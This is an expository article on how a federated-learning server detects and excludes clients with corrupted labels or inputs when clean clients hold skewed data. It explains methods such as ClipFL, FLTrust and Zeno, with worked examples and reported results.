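# Detecting and excluding corrupted clients in federated learning when clients hold different data

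## What is a corrupted client, and what can the server see of it?

Federated learning is a method of training one machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or organisations that own them. A central server coordinates the participants, known as clients, which may be phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends the server only the result of that training. Google researchers introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) to learn from phone users' photos and typed messages, which are too private to collect.

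In federated learning, the server cannot inspect the data that the model is trained on. If a hospital has mislabelled a third of its scans, nobody outside the hospital can open the files and notice. A client with many wrong labels or damaged inputs is called corrupted, while a clean client has correct labels and intact inputs. The server has to use indirect evidence to tell them apart, which is harder because clean clients can also differ greatly from one another.

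### One round of training

The standard algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg. Training runs in rounds, and Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FNBench*, a benchmark for federated learning with wrong labels, divide a round into four steps:

1. The server sends the current global model to a selection of clients.
2. Each selected client trains that model on its own data, usually for several passes.
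3. Each client sends its trained model back.
4. The server averages the models it has received, giving more weight to clients with more data.

In symbols, the last step is

$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w^k_{t+1}$$

where $S_t$ is the set of clients selected in round $t$, $w^k_{t+1}$ is the model that client $k$ returns, $n_k$ is its number of training examples and $n$ is the total over the selected clients. What a client sends back is its update, whether it sends the trained model or only the difference from the model it received. The server can compute either from the other.

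Suppose the model has a single parameter, currently 1.00, and three clients take part. Client A has 600 examples and returns 1.20, client B has 300 and returns 0.90, and client C has 100 and returns 2.00. The new value is 0.6 × 1.20 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 2.00 = 1.19. Without C it would have been 1.10, so C nearly doubled the step with only a tenth of the data. If C had held 600 examples and A only 100, the new value would have been 1.59. The server can see that C's number is unusual, but not whether C has bad labels or good data of a kind that A and B lack.

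### How data go wrong

A client can have wrong labels without any malicious intent. Jiang and colleagues list several causes. The client may label its data automatically, either by collecting pictures from websites and using keywords in the surrounding text as labels, or by using an imperfect model. Its annotators may lack the expertise that a field such as medicine requires. It may also see too little reward in taking part to label carefully. Other clients mislabel on purpose.

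Researchers describe label errors with a noise rate, μ, the share of a client's labels that are wrong, and a transition matrix, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the share of examples truly of class $i$ that carry the label $j$. Here are two matrices for the classes cat, dog, deer and frog, both with μ = 0.3:

$$T_{\text{symmetric}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.1&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.7&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0.7&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0.1&0.7\end{pmatrix}\qquad T_{\text{pair flip}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3&0&0\\0&0.7&0.3&0\\0&0&0.7&0.3\\0.3&0&0&0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

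Symmetric noise spreads the errors evenly over all the other classes. With $K$ classes, each diagonal entry of the transition matrix is 1 − μ and every other entry is μ/(K − 1). A pair flip sends all the errors of a class to one other class, so with μ = 0.3, 30% of the cats might be labelled as dogs and none as frogs.

The same noise rate can therefore cause quite different amounts of damage, depending on the type of noise. *Federated Learning Client Pruning for Noisy Labels* (Morafah, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of symmetric noise with six classes. At a noise rate of μ = 0.8, 20% of the examples in a class have the right label and 16% have each wrong one, so the right label is still the most common. Under a pair flip, the wrong label becomes the majority once μ exceeds 0.5.

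Real label errors are messier than either matrix. In one set of labels that paid online workers gave CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, about 40% are wrong, and the mistakes follow what people find hard to tell apart. Clothing1M, a million pictures from shopping websites with labels taken from the surrounding text, has a noise rate of about 39%, according to Jiang and colleagues. Errors like those in Clothing1M are systematic, because they come from the collection process and recur wherever it is used. *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (Tsai, Yen and Chen, 2026) simulated an extreme version, in which each class is relabelled as the next (every 1 becomes a 2, every 2 a 3, and so on up to some class). This did more harm than random mislabelling, and with seven classes shifted the model failed to learn.

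Clients may also make different kinds of labeling errors. Peng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Second Opinion for Every Label*, built a test with 20 clients that each had 40% of their labels wrong. At nine clients, all the mislabeled examples of a class got the same wrong label, while at the rest the errors were spread over all the other classes. Pooled over all clients, the most common wrong label for a class accounted for only a third of that class's errors, so a single matrix of label errors for the whole federation would hide the error patterns of most clients.

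That test also shows that "corrupted client" is a simplification. Morafah and colleagues divide clients into a clean set and a noisy set, which makes finding the noisy set a well-defined task. When every client has the same noise rate, as in the test by Peng and colleagues, there is no clean set to keep. In some runs by Jiang and colleagues, the noise rate rises in even steps from 0 at the first client to 0.8 at the last, so someone has to choose the rate above which a client counts as corrupted.

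Damage to the inputs has had less attention. Simulations usually add a different amount of random noise to each client's pictures. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (Li, Diao and colleagues, 2021) gives client $i$ of $N$ Gaussian noise with variance σ·i/N, so with σ = 0.1 and ten clients the variance rises from 0.01 for the first client to 0.1 for the last. *FedTopo* (2025) uses similarly graded noise but leaves one client without any as a control. Both papers treat the noise as a natural difference between clients, such as different cameras might produce, rather than as a fault. Li and colleagues found that differences in the inputs did little harm to federated averaging except on CIFAR-10. Whether a client with a blurry camera counts as corrupted depends on how blurry the pictures are and what the model is for.

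Deliberate label flipping, like accidental label error, corrupts a client's update through its training data. *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) studies an attack in which malicious clients swap labels in pairs (0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on) and then run the normal training code. Security researchers call this data poisoning, as opposed to model poisoning, where the attacker edits the update itself. Because the flipped labels affect the update only through normal training, detectors built against attackers often appear in work on accidental errors.

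### Clean clients with different data

Data are IID ("independent and identically distributed") when every client's examples are random draws from the same source. Client data are almost never IID. *FL-CLEANER* (Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira, 2025) lists four ways they differ: the mix of classes, what the inputs of a given class look like, quality and quantity. On this view, corruption is one more kind of difference.

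The most important difference between clients here is label skew, which means that they hold different proportions of the classes. Li and colleagues give the example of hospitals that specialise in certain diseases and so have more records of them. In a ten-class task, a client with only cats and dogs will return a model that does badly on the other eight classes, even if all its labels are right, much as a mislabelled client would.

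To study skew, researchers artificially split an ordinary dataset among clients, most often using a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over ways to divide a whole into shares. They draw a separate random split for each class. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which five clients receive 15%, 52%, 10%, 20% and 3% of a class. A different client will probably get the largest share of the next class. The parameter α sets how uneven the splits are, with smaller values making them more uneven.

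For ten classes and ten clients, the formula for the distribution gives the following:

| α | Chance that one client gets over half of a given class | Classes (of ten) of which an average client gets under 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2% | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 6.2 |

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class, so "under 1%" means fewer than 50 pictures. At α = 1.0, a typical client has some pictures from nearly every class. At α = 0.1, it has almost none from six classes, and in most classes a single client holds most of the pictures. *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024) plots splits at α = 0.05 in which clients hold only two or three classes.

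Dividing the data class by class also makes clients unequal in size. With CIFAR-10 and 20 clients, Rahman and colleagues got clients of 1,244 to 4,835 examples at α = 1.0 and of 143 to 10,704 at α = 0.1. Since federated averaging weights clients by size, the largest client in the second split has about 75 times the influence of the smallest. Hsu, Qi and Brown avoid this in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019) by drawing a class mix for each client and giving each of the 100 clients 500 images. Two studies that both report α = 0.1 may therefore have tested quite different data splits.

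Neither recipe is a substitute for real clients. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a fixed α mostly changes the label proportions and leaves out much else that varies in practice, so results can look more accurate and stable than they would in a real deployment. Most tests of detectors use splits of this kind.

### What the server has to go on

In the simplest set-up, the server receives each client's update separately and can examine it. Ben Ghali and colleagues assume a server of this kind, which can inspect the weights and inner layers of each returned model. To find an odd update, the server also needs a standard of what is normal. The usual standard assumes that most clients are clean and that clean clients send similar updates. Label skew makes the second assumption less safe. Methods that build up a record of each client need the same clients to come back, which is plausible for 20 hospitals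 but not for a large population of phones. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes perhaps 10,000 phones per round out of ten million, so a given phone would take part about once in a thousand rounds.

Individual updates can also leak private data. For example, an update to a model that predicts the next word can reveal which words a person has typed. The averaging step needs only the sum of the updates and the sum of the data sizes, so Bonawitz and colleagues designed secure aggregation, cryptography that lets the server learn those sums and nothing else about any client. *CQSA* (2026) notes that the server then loses much of its ability to spot bad participants. It can judge a single client only by comparing sums over different groups, which works only if the groups change and one member's effect is large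 enough to detect.

A server may have a validation set of correctly labelled examples, which it uses to score models but not to train them. Morafah and colleagues score each returned model this way. The method assumes that the labels are correct, that the examples resemble the clients' data, and that someone was able to collect them. Rahman and colleagues point out that collecting them can be hard when labelled examples have to stay with the clients, which is often the reason for using federated learning. Peng and colleagues assume no clean labels anywhere.

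Finally, the server can use what clients report about themselves. In Rahman and colleagues' scheme, each client runs the global model on its own data before training and reports how many examples of each class it has and how many the model classified correctly. With ten classes, this report takes 84 bytes. A client with wrong labels will tend to report low accuracy, because a reasonably good model's predictions will often differ from those labels. This works even if the client doesn't know its labels are wrong, but the client must report honestly and be willing to disclose its class counts.

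Tsai and colleagues reject self-reports because clients may not have a full picture of their own data, may not want to share it, and may lie in order to be selected. An attacker who flips labels can easily fake the score by training the model on the flipped labels and testing it on the original ones. A client whose data was corrupted by accident wouldn't use this trick, but it may still want to be selected. Federated averaging already relies on one self-reported number, the client's count of its own examples, which it uses as the weight $n_k$.

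### Measuring a detector

Whatever the evidence, a detector usually turns it into a suspicion score for each client and flags those above some threshold. Take ten clients, three of them corrupted, and a threshold of 0.5:

| Client | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Corrupted? | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
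| Flagged? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |

Precision is the share of flagged clients that are corrupted, here two of four (A and C), or 50%. Recall is the share of corrupted clients that the detector flags, here two of three (A and C), or 67%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean clients that the detector flags, here two of seven (B and D), or 29%.

All three depend on the threshold, but AUC does not, because it is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen corrupted client has a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table has 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of one corrupted and one clean client. A outscores all seven clean clients, C outscores six and F outscores four, so the AUC is 17/21, or about 0.81.

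Precision also depends on how common corruption is. If only three of 100 clients are corrupted, the same detector, at the same recall and false-positive rate, finds two of the three and also flags about 28 clean clients. Its precision falls from 50% to about 7%, while its AUC stays at 0.81. If no client is corrupted, every flag is a mistake, and only the false-positive rate can measure the harm.

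## How does a server screen clients with a clean validation set?

A server with a validation set can test every model that clients return. A client that trained on wrong labels will tend to return a model that scores lower. Tsai and colleagues checked this with 100 clients holding 500 examples each. The first ten clients had no wrong labels, the next ten had 10%, and so on up to 90%. The accuracy of the returned models fell as the share of wrong labels rose, but it also fell when clients held fewer classes and every label was right. Tsai and colleagues concede that their score cannot separate the two causes, which is a problem for every method below.

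### ClipFL

Morafah and colleagues turned the test into a procedure for removing clients, which they call ClipFL. In their main experiments it has four steps:

1. In each of the first 80 rounds, the server draws 10 of the 100 clients at random and measures the accuracy of each returned model on the validation set.
2. It averages only the m = 5 most accurate models. Each of the other five clients gets one mark.
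3. After round 80, the server ranks all clients by their marks (the "noise candidacy score") and removes the p = 50% of clients with the most.
4. For another 40 rounds, it runs ordinary federated averaging with the clients that remain.

The server counts marks over many rounds because one bad test is weak evidence that a client is corrupted. Early in training even clean clients return weak models, and a client with an unusual mix of classes may also test badly. Testing repeatedly helps with the first problem but not the second, because a client has the same class mix every time the server samples it.

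For the simulation, Morafah and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They divided 45,000 pictures among the clients, gave the server 5,000 as its validation set and kept 10,000 to test the global model. They then picked 50 clients at random and corrupted their labels with symmetric noise, at a noise rate of 0.5 or 0.8. The clients' data were either IID or skewed with α = 0.5. Training started from a small image model that had already learned from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. With federated averaging as the base method, the results were these:

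| Data | μ | Precision | Clean clients removed (of 50) | Test accuracy without removal | Test accuracy with ClipFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 0.5 | 98% | 1 | 55.6% | 69.4% |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 0.8 | 94% | 3 | 42.2% | 59.1% |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.5 | 0.5 | 72% | 14 | 43.4% | 49.6% |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.5 | 0.8 | 80% | 10 | 34.6% | 48.3% |
| CIFAR-100, IID | 0.5 | 94% | 3 | 42.1% | 43.2% |
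| CIFAR-100, IID | 0.8 | 92% | 4 | 31.7% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-100, α = 0.5 | 0.5 | 84% | 8 | 40.2% | 42.7% |
| CIFAR-100, α = 0.5 | 0.8 | 90% | 5 | 31.4% | 37.0% |

The server removed as many clients as were corrupted, so recall equals precision and the false-positive rate is 100% minus precision. In the third row, the server removed 36 corrupted clients and 14 clean ones, and kept 14 corrupted ones. Removing 50 clients at random would have caught 25 corrupted ones on average, a precision of 50%. So on skewed CIFAR-10 data at the lower noise rate, ClipFL's 72% precision was less than halfway from chance to perfect.

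The pattern in that row also appeared when Morafah and colleagues repeated everything with three other training methods (FedProx, FedNova and FedAdam), which change how clients train or how the server combines their models. Over all four methods, precision was 88 to 98% on IID data. On skewed CIFAR-10 at μ = 0.5 it was 66 to 74%, so the server lost 13 to 17 clean clients. In the other skewed settings it was 80 to 94%. On skewed data, the higher noise rate usually made the sorting easier, presumably because a model trained on 80% wrong labels is bad enough to stand out from one trained on an unusual mix of classes.

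Test accuracy rose even where ClipFL sorted clients poorly. In one case, 14 of the 50 remaining clients were corrupted, but this was down from 50% of all clients to 28%, and accuracy rose by about six points. Near-perfect sorting sometimes gained very little. On IID CIFAR-100 at μ = 0.5, 47 of the 50 removed clients were corrupted, yet accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. With 100 classes and half the labels wrong, the right label still appears on 50% of the pictures in a class and each wrong label on about 0.5%. The corrupted clients' data was therefore still useful for training, and removing them discarded nearly half of the training data. In three of the 32 comparisons, all at μ = 0.5, ClipFL lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 2.7 points.

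The gains were also smaller when training began from random weights instead of the ImageNet model. In these runs, ClipFL raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 at μ = 0.5 from 42.2% to 49.5% with IID data and from 34.5% to 38.6% with skewed data. Morafah and colleagues also used these runs to test three methods that keep the corrupted clients. The best was FedCorr, in which clients replace suspicious labels with the global model's predictions. ClipFL beat both FedCorr and plain averaging in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were IID CIFAR-100 at μ = 0.5, where plain averaging reached 21.1% against ClipFL's 20.7%, and skewed CIFAR-10 at μ = 0.8, where FedCorr reached 39.1% against ClipFL's 38.5%.

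Removing clients also cuts communication by 17%. After round 80, the server draws 5 of the 50 remaining clients each round instead of 10 of 100, so it exchanges models 1,000 times over the whole run instead of 1,200.

### What the server would not know in practice

These experiments favor the method most by setting the removal share p to the true share of corrupted clients. Morafah and colleagues set p to 50% when half of the clients were corrupted, and to 30% and 80% when they changed the corrupted share to those values. A real server doesn't know this share. If it keeps p at 50% when only ten of 100 clients are corrupted, it removes at least 40 clean clients, and its precision cannot exceed 20%. If no clients are corrupted, it still removes 50.

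Morafah and colleagues varied p, the share of clients removed, while holding the true share of corrupted clients at 50%. Removing 40 to 60% worked best, and accuracy declined when more were removed, so the server has some room for error in setting p. They also found that m = 2 was too strict and that 30 rounds of scoring were too few. But they ran all of these checks on IID data, where sorting clients is easy, so the results offer little guidance on how to set m, p or the number of rounds for clients with different class mixes.

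There is also a flaw in the way the marks add up. The noise candidacy score is a plain count, and the server does not draw every client equally often. Over 80 rounds a client comes up eight times on average, but about nine clients in 100 come up four times or fewer and about ten come up twelve times or more. Compare these two:

| | Times drawn | Times below the cut | Marks | Marks per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
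| Corrupted client | 4 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Clean client | 12 | 5 | 5 | 42% |

The published algorithm excludes the clean client first because that client has more marks for failed tests, even though the corrupted client failed every test it took. Dividing each client's marks by the number of times it was drawn would put the corrupted client first, but the algorithm does not do this.

The fixed cut at m = 5 also produces some wrong marks. When half of the clients are corrupted, a draw of ten contains exactly five corrupted clients only about a quarter of the time. In 37% of rounds it contains six or more clean clients, and the server then has to mark at least one of them, however good its test is. With a perfect ranking the effect is modest, because a clean client would collect about one mark in 80 rounds and a corrupted client about seven. The fixed cut matters more when the test is unreliable.

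Whether ClipFL helps also depends on the noise rate, the share of a corrupted client's labels that are wrong. On IID CIFAR-10, plain federated averaging beat ClipFL at noise rates below about 30%, and ClipFL was ahead from 40% upwards. At noise rates of 80% and above, ClipFL led by at least 11 points when 30% of clients were corrupted and by at least 18 points when 80% were. So a server would want to know the noise rate as well as the number of corrupted clients before removing any.

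### A cut that depends on the round

The server could instead flag only clients that do much worse than the others in the same round. Shrestha and Joshi (2026), in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, measure how much each client's update, applied alone, changes the global model's accuracy on 1,000 validation images. They subtract the round's median change from each client's change, then divide by 1.4826 times the median distance from that median, a measure of spread. A client fails if its result is below −3.5.

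Suppose five clients change accuracy by +0.5, +0.3, 0, −0.4 and −6 points. The median is 0 and the median distance from it is 0.4, so the spread is about 0.59. The client at −0.4 scores about −0.7 and passes, although its update made the model worse. The client at −6 scores about −10 and fails. Shrestha and Joshi allow small drops in accuracy because a clean client with an unusual class mix can lower accuracy on its own but still help once the server averages its update with others.

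They tested the rule on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 50 clients, a fifth of which had every label moved to the next class. The full rule also rejects updates that differ too much from the others in direction or size, so the results don't measure the validation test alone.

| | Corrupted updates rejected | Clean updates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No corrupted clients, α = 0.5 | – | 10.1% |
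| One in five corrupted, α = 0.5 | 95.8% | 9.7% |
| One in five corrupted, α = 0.1 | 88.6% | 23.1% |

The result in the first row is clearly better than a fixed quota, which would reject half of the updates when no client is corrupted. But clean clients outnumber corrupted ones four to one in this test, so the rates at α = 0.1 imply that slightly more than half of all rejected updates came from clean clients.

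Shrestha and Joshi also tried averaging every update, weighted by its validation score, instead of rejecting the poor ones. Weighting was as accurate as rejection at α = 0.5 (98.4%) and more accurate at α = 0.1 (96.5% against 95.3%). Clients that score far below the median get almost no weight, so weighting can protect the model nearly as well as rejection, and a clean client that scores slightly low still has some influence.

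### FLTrust

*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), a widely used method designed against malicious clients, also relies on weighting. The server again needs clean examples, called a root dataset, but it trains on them instead of using them as a test. The default root dataset has only 100 examples.

In every round the server sends out the global model as usual and also trains its own copy on the root set, exactly as a client would. This gives a server update $g_0$ to set beside each client's update $g_i$. The server then compares directions. The cosine similarity of two updates is 1 if they change the parameters in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A client's trust score is

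$$TS_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\langle g_i,g_0\rangle}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}\right)$$

so any update that points away from the server's gets a score of zero. Next the server stretches or shrinks every update to the length of its own, and takes the average weighted by trust:

$$g=\frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j}\sum_i TS_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i$$

Take a model with two parameters and a server update of (0.3, 0.4), whose length is 0.5:

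| Client | Update | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.96 | (0.4, 0.3) |
| B | (0, 0.2) | 0.80 | 0.80 | (0, 0.5) |
| C | (−0.4, 0.1) | −0.39 | 0 | – |

The new global update is (0.96 × (0.4, 0.3) + 0.80 × (0, 0.5)) / 1.76, or about (0.22, 0.39). Rescaling has halved A's update and multiplied B's by 2.5. C has no influence in this round, whether its labels are wrong or it holds classes that pull the model in another direction.

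The formula leaves out the number of examples a client holds. *Federated Art Chase* (2026), which applies FLTrust to fine-tuning a partly trained model, points out that a client's influence then depends only on the direction of its update. The server therefore doesn't have to trust the example count a client reports, but a clean client with 10,000 examples can count for no more than one with 150.

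Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust with a fifth of the clients corrupted. In the test closest to bad labelling, those clients reversed the order of the classes in their labels, so that with ten classes 0 became 9 and 1 became 8. The figures are test error rates:

| Data | Averaging, all clean | Averaging, labels flipped | FLTrust, all clean | FLTrust, labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 4% | 6% | 5% | 5% |
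| Clothing pictures (Fashion-MNIST) | 10% | 14% | 11% | 11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16% | 21% | 18% | 18% |
| Activity sensors on phones | 3% | 17% | 4% | 4% |
| Tissue images (CH-MNIST) | 10% | 12% | 10% | 12% |

When all clients were clean, FLTrust lost at most two points. With flipped labels, its gain ranged from zero on tissue images to 13 points on phone sensor data. The phone data deserve the most weight because the 30 clients are real people, each with their own recordings. FLTrust's reputation comes mostly from a different test, in which attackers edit their updates directly. One such attack raised the error of plain averaging on CIFAR-10 to 81%, while FLTrust's error stayed at 20%.

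Accidental errors are often milder than these flips, which made every label wrong. A client with a third of its labels wrong still trains mostly on correct ones, so its update will probably point in roughly the right direction and keep a good part of its weight. FLTrust would then reduce the client's influence rather than exclude it.

The skew in these tests was also fairly mild. Except on the phone data, each client got about half of its examples from one main class and the rest evenly from the others. With 60,000 digits split among 100 clients, each client had about 300 examples of its main class and 33 of each other class. At α = 0.1, by contrast, a typical client has no examples of most classes.

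Even under this mild skew, clean clients sometimes got a score of zero. Cao and colleagues tried a version of FLTrust that keeps negative cosines instead of replacing them with zero. On the digits, with no corrupted clients, its error was 28%, against 5% for the normal version. The two versions differ only when some cosine is negative, so some clean clients must have sent updates that pointed away from the server's.

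### When the server's examples do not resemble the clients' data

Cao and colleagues prove that FLTrust learns a model within a bounded distance of the best possible one, however many clients are malicious. The proof assumes that the root set and every client's data are independent samples from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover label skew or a root set drawn from a different distribution than the clients' data. Experiments are needed to show how FLTrust performs in those cases. The proof also assumes a loss function with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have.

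They tested one kind of mismatch, a root set with too many examples of a single class. The first column below shows results for a balanced set, and the figures are again error rates.

| Share of the root set from one class | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, all clients clean | 5% | 5% | 6% | 8% | 11% | 80% |
| Digits, labels flipped | 5% | 5% | 8% | 10% | 25% | 89% |
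| CIFAR-10, all clients clean | 18% | 18% | 18% | 21% | 90% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, labels flipped | 18% | 19% | 20% | 24% | 90% | 90% |

FLTrust tolerates a good deal of imbalance in the root set. Little changes when 40 of the 100 pictures come from one class and six or seven come from each of the others. When one class makes up 80%, only about two pictures of each other class remain, and on CIFAR-10 the model does no better than guessing among the ten classes, even when every client is clean. This is probably because the server's own update now pushes the model towards one class, and the rule favours clients that push the same way.

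In *FoggyTrust*, Rassou and Gonzalez (2026) argue that this kind of mismatch is normal when clients differ, because no single root set can represent all of them. A clean client then gets a low trust score only because its data differ from the server's examples. They propose sorting clients into groups with similar data and giving each group its own root set. On CIFAR-10, this helped a great deal against attackers who edit their updates, but not against flipped labels, where accuracy was 50.0% with group root sets and 52.8% with a single one. Using group root sets also multiplies the clean data needed. When they split one set of 100 digits among ten groups instead of collecting 100 for each, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 78.8% over the same number of rounds.

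When Rassou and Gonzalez repeated the original tests with all clients clean, FLTrust reached 53% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the 82% that Cao and colleagues had reported. This gap raises doubt about the published figures too. Rassou and Gonzalez suspect that the original tests started from a pre-trained model or used a preprocessing step that the paper did not mention.

Rassou and Gonzalez also tested the methods on photographs from wildlife cameras in a South African semi-desert, a South African savanna and the Serengeti grassland, with ten clients in each region. Plain federated averaging beat both trust-based methods there, with and without flipped labels. They think that light, weather and camera position vary so much within a region that even a regional root set is a poor guide. They trained for only 200 rounds, so the results are weak evidence of how the methods would compare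 after longer training, but this is one of the few tests on photographs that differ for natural reasons.

### Can a server hold clean data at all?

ClipFL and FLTrust both depend on someone having collected correct labels, which other researchers have objected to. In *Federated Noisy Client Learning*, Tam, Li and colleagues (2021) criticise earlier methods that used benchmark data on the server to score clients or select their examples. They argue that such data are hard to obtain in real applications and that needing them limits the tasks a method can be used for. Kang, Hu and Li go further in *FedLID* (2026), arguing that assuming the server has such data contradicts the privacy principle of federated learning, since the server is supposed to know nothing about the clients' data before training starts.

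The privacy half of that objection seems overstated, because a server learns nothing about any client by buying or labeling 1,000 pictures of its own. But a server that knows nothing about the clients' data can't check that its pictures resemble that data, and the experiments with lopsided root sets show what can happen when they don't.

Cao and colleagues reply that the cost is small. FLTrust needs only a hundred examples, and a company can ask its own staff to produce them, as Google did when employees typed on its phone keyboard to create clean data for next-word prediction. They accept that FLTrust may fail if the root set contains bad labels, which could easily happen if the server collected it from the internet. Morafah and colleagues point to health bodies that maintain carefully labelled public datasets, and to paid online workers whose labels experts check. They say the set needs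 to be 1 to 5% of the size of the clients' combined data, which would be 450 to 2,250 pictures in their experiments.

Morafah and colleagues also tested ClipFL with a validation set of 10,000 synthetic pictures, generated by Stable Diffusion, a public model that draws images from text descriptions. With federated averaging, ClipFL lost at most 0.65 points of test accuracy compared with using real validation pictures, on both IID and skewed data. This is encouraging for similar tasks, but image generators are trained on huge numbers of pictures of everyday things such as cats and lorries. The result isn't evidence that the method would work for scans of a rare disease, since the generator may have been trained on as few examples as the server has.

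Some servers can get a clean validation set with almost no extra effort. In *Federated Art Chase*, the provider trains the model on clean data before any client joins, so it can keep back 100 images per class for FLTrust. Many companies that fine-tune an existing model with their customers' help could probably do the same, as long as the customers' data still resemble the data the provider started with. *H+* (2025) instead considers a server that holds no data but knows for certain that at least one client is honest. A hospital that has audited its records could be that client, but the server would then be comparing every client with that hospital's mix of patients.

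A server with clean data could also train on them. Cao and colleagues tested this for the digits, and a model trained on the 100 root examples alone had an error of 21%, against 5% for FLTrust with the clients' help. Adding the server's own update to the average raised FLTrust's error to 7%, because an update from so few examples received the highest possible trust. ClipFL's validation set of 5,000 pictures is as large as the data of eleven average clients, but Morafah and colleagues do not compare ClipFL with a model that also trains on those pictures. Part of its advantage over plain averaging may therefore be available to any server that adds its clean examples to the training.

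## Can a client be judged by its effect on the joint model?

ClipFL tests each client's model on its own, but a model that does badly alone can still improve the average. A server could instead score a client by its marginal effect, which is the difference in validation performance between the joint models built with and without that client.

### Rejection on negative impact

The idea is older than federated learning. An operator who trains a spam filter on users' mail risks training it on wrongly labelled emails, some of which a spammer may have planted. Under a rule called "reject on negative impact", the operator trains the filter with and without a given email and discards the email if it makes the filter clearly worse. Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, credit the rule to Barreno and colleagues and extend it from single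 examples to whole clients. In each round, their error-rate-based rejection has three steps:

1. For each client, the server combines the returned models twice, once with that client's model and once without it.
2. It measures both error rates on the validation set. The client's impact is the error rate with it minus the error rate without it.
3. It drops the c clients with the largest impact and combines the rest. Here c is an upper limit on the number of corrupted clients, which the server has to know beforehand.

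Fang and colleagues' validation set had only 100 examples, so the error rate could change only in steps of one percentage point. One client among 100 will rarely change the joint model's error rate by that much, so many clients probably have a measured effect of zero. They also tried the procedure with the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The loss changes whenever the model gives the right answer a higher or lower probability, so it can distinguish clients whose effect on the error rate is the same.

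Fang and colleagues tested both rules on handwritten digits, with 20 of 100 clients sending updates altered to do as much damage as possible. The server combined models by taking the median of each parameter. One type of attack raised the error from 13% to 19%. Loss-based rejection brought it back to 13%, while error-rate-based rejection raised it to 25%. Under another type of attack, both rules made the error worse, at 20% and 21% compared with 17% for the median alone. They attribute such harm to the removal of clean models. They also warn that the model will be slower to learn from new kinds of data, because the server may mistake a client with such data for a malicious one.

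Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, score each update by what it does to the current model when applied alone, as Shrestha and Joshi do. They designed the method for distributed training, in which each worker sends a gradient from one batch of examples instead of a model trained for several passes. If $w$ is the current model, $u$ a worker's gradient, $\gamma$ the step size and $f$ the loss on a few clean examples, the score is

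$$\text{Score}(u)=f(w)-f(w-\gamma u)-\rho\lVert u\rVert^2$$

The first two terms give the drop in loss that the update causes. The last term penalizes length, since a long bad update does more damage than a short one. Suppose the loss is 2.00 and ρ = 0.0005. An update with squared length 100 that cuts the loss to 1.80 scores 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. An update with squared length 20 that cuts it to 1.97 scores 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02. An update with squared length 100 that raises it to 2.10 scores −0.10 − 0.05 = −0.15. The server drops the b updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest.

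Zeno can work when most workers are faulty because it compares updates with clean data, not with each other. Xie and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 workers, some of which had reversed labels, as in the FLTrust tests. With 12 faulty workers, Zeno did much better than averaging, the median or Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. With eight faulty workers, plain averaging also did well. Xie and colleagues explain that reversed labels do not make gradients longer, so the correct gradients can cancel out those of a faulty minority.

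Zeno could score the workers with four clean examples per round. When each worker had different data, faulty gradients were harder to tell from correct ones, but Zeno still made progress. In that test, however, the server drew its four examples from the whole dataset, which a federated server does not have.

Their convergence proof also gives an upper limit on the error when the server excludes workers. If all workers draw from the same data and the server drops exactly the faulty ones, the error that remains after long training shrinks as more correct workers join. If workers hold different data, the limit includes an extra term proportional to b/m, the share of the m workers that the server drops, and longer training does not remove it. The error that exclusion actually adds may be smaller than this term.

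### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

The difference that Fang and colleagues compute is a leave-one-out score. Write $v(S)$ for the validation score of the joint model built from a set of clients $S$, and $N$ for the set of all $n$ clients. Then

$$\text{LOO}_i=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$$

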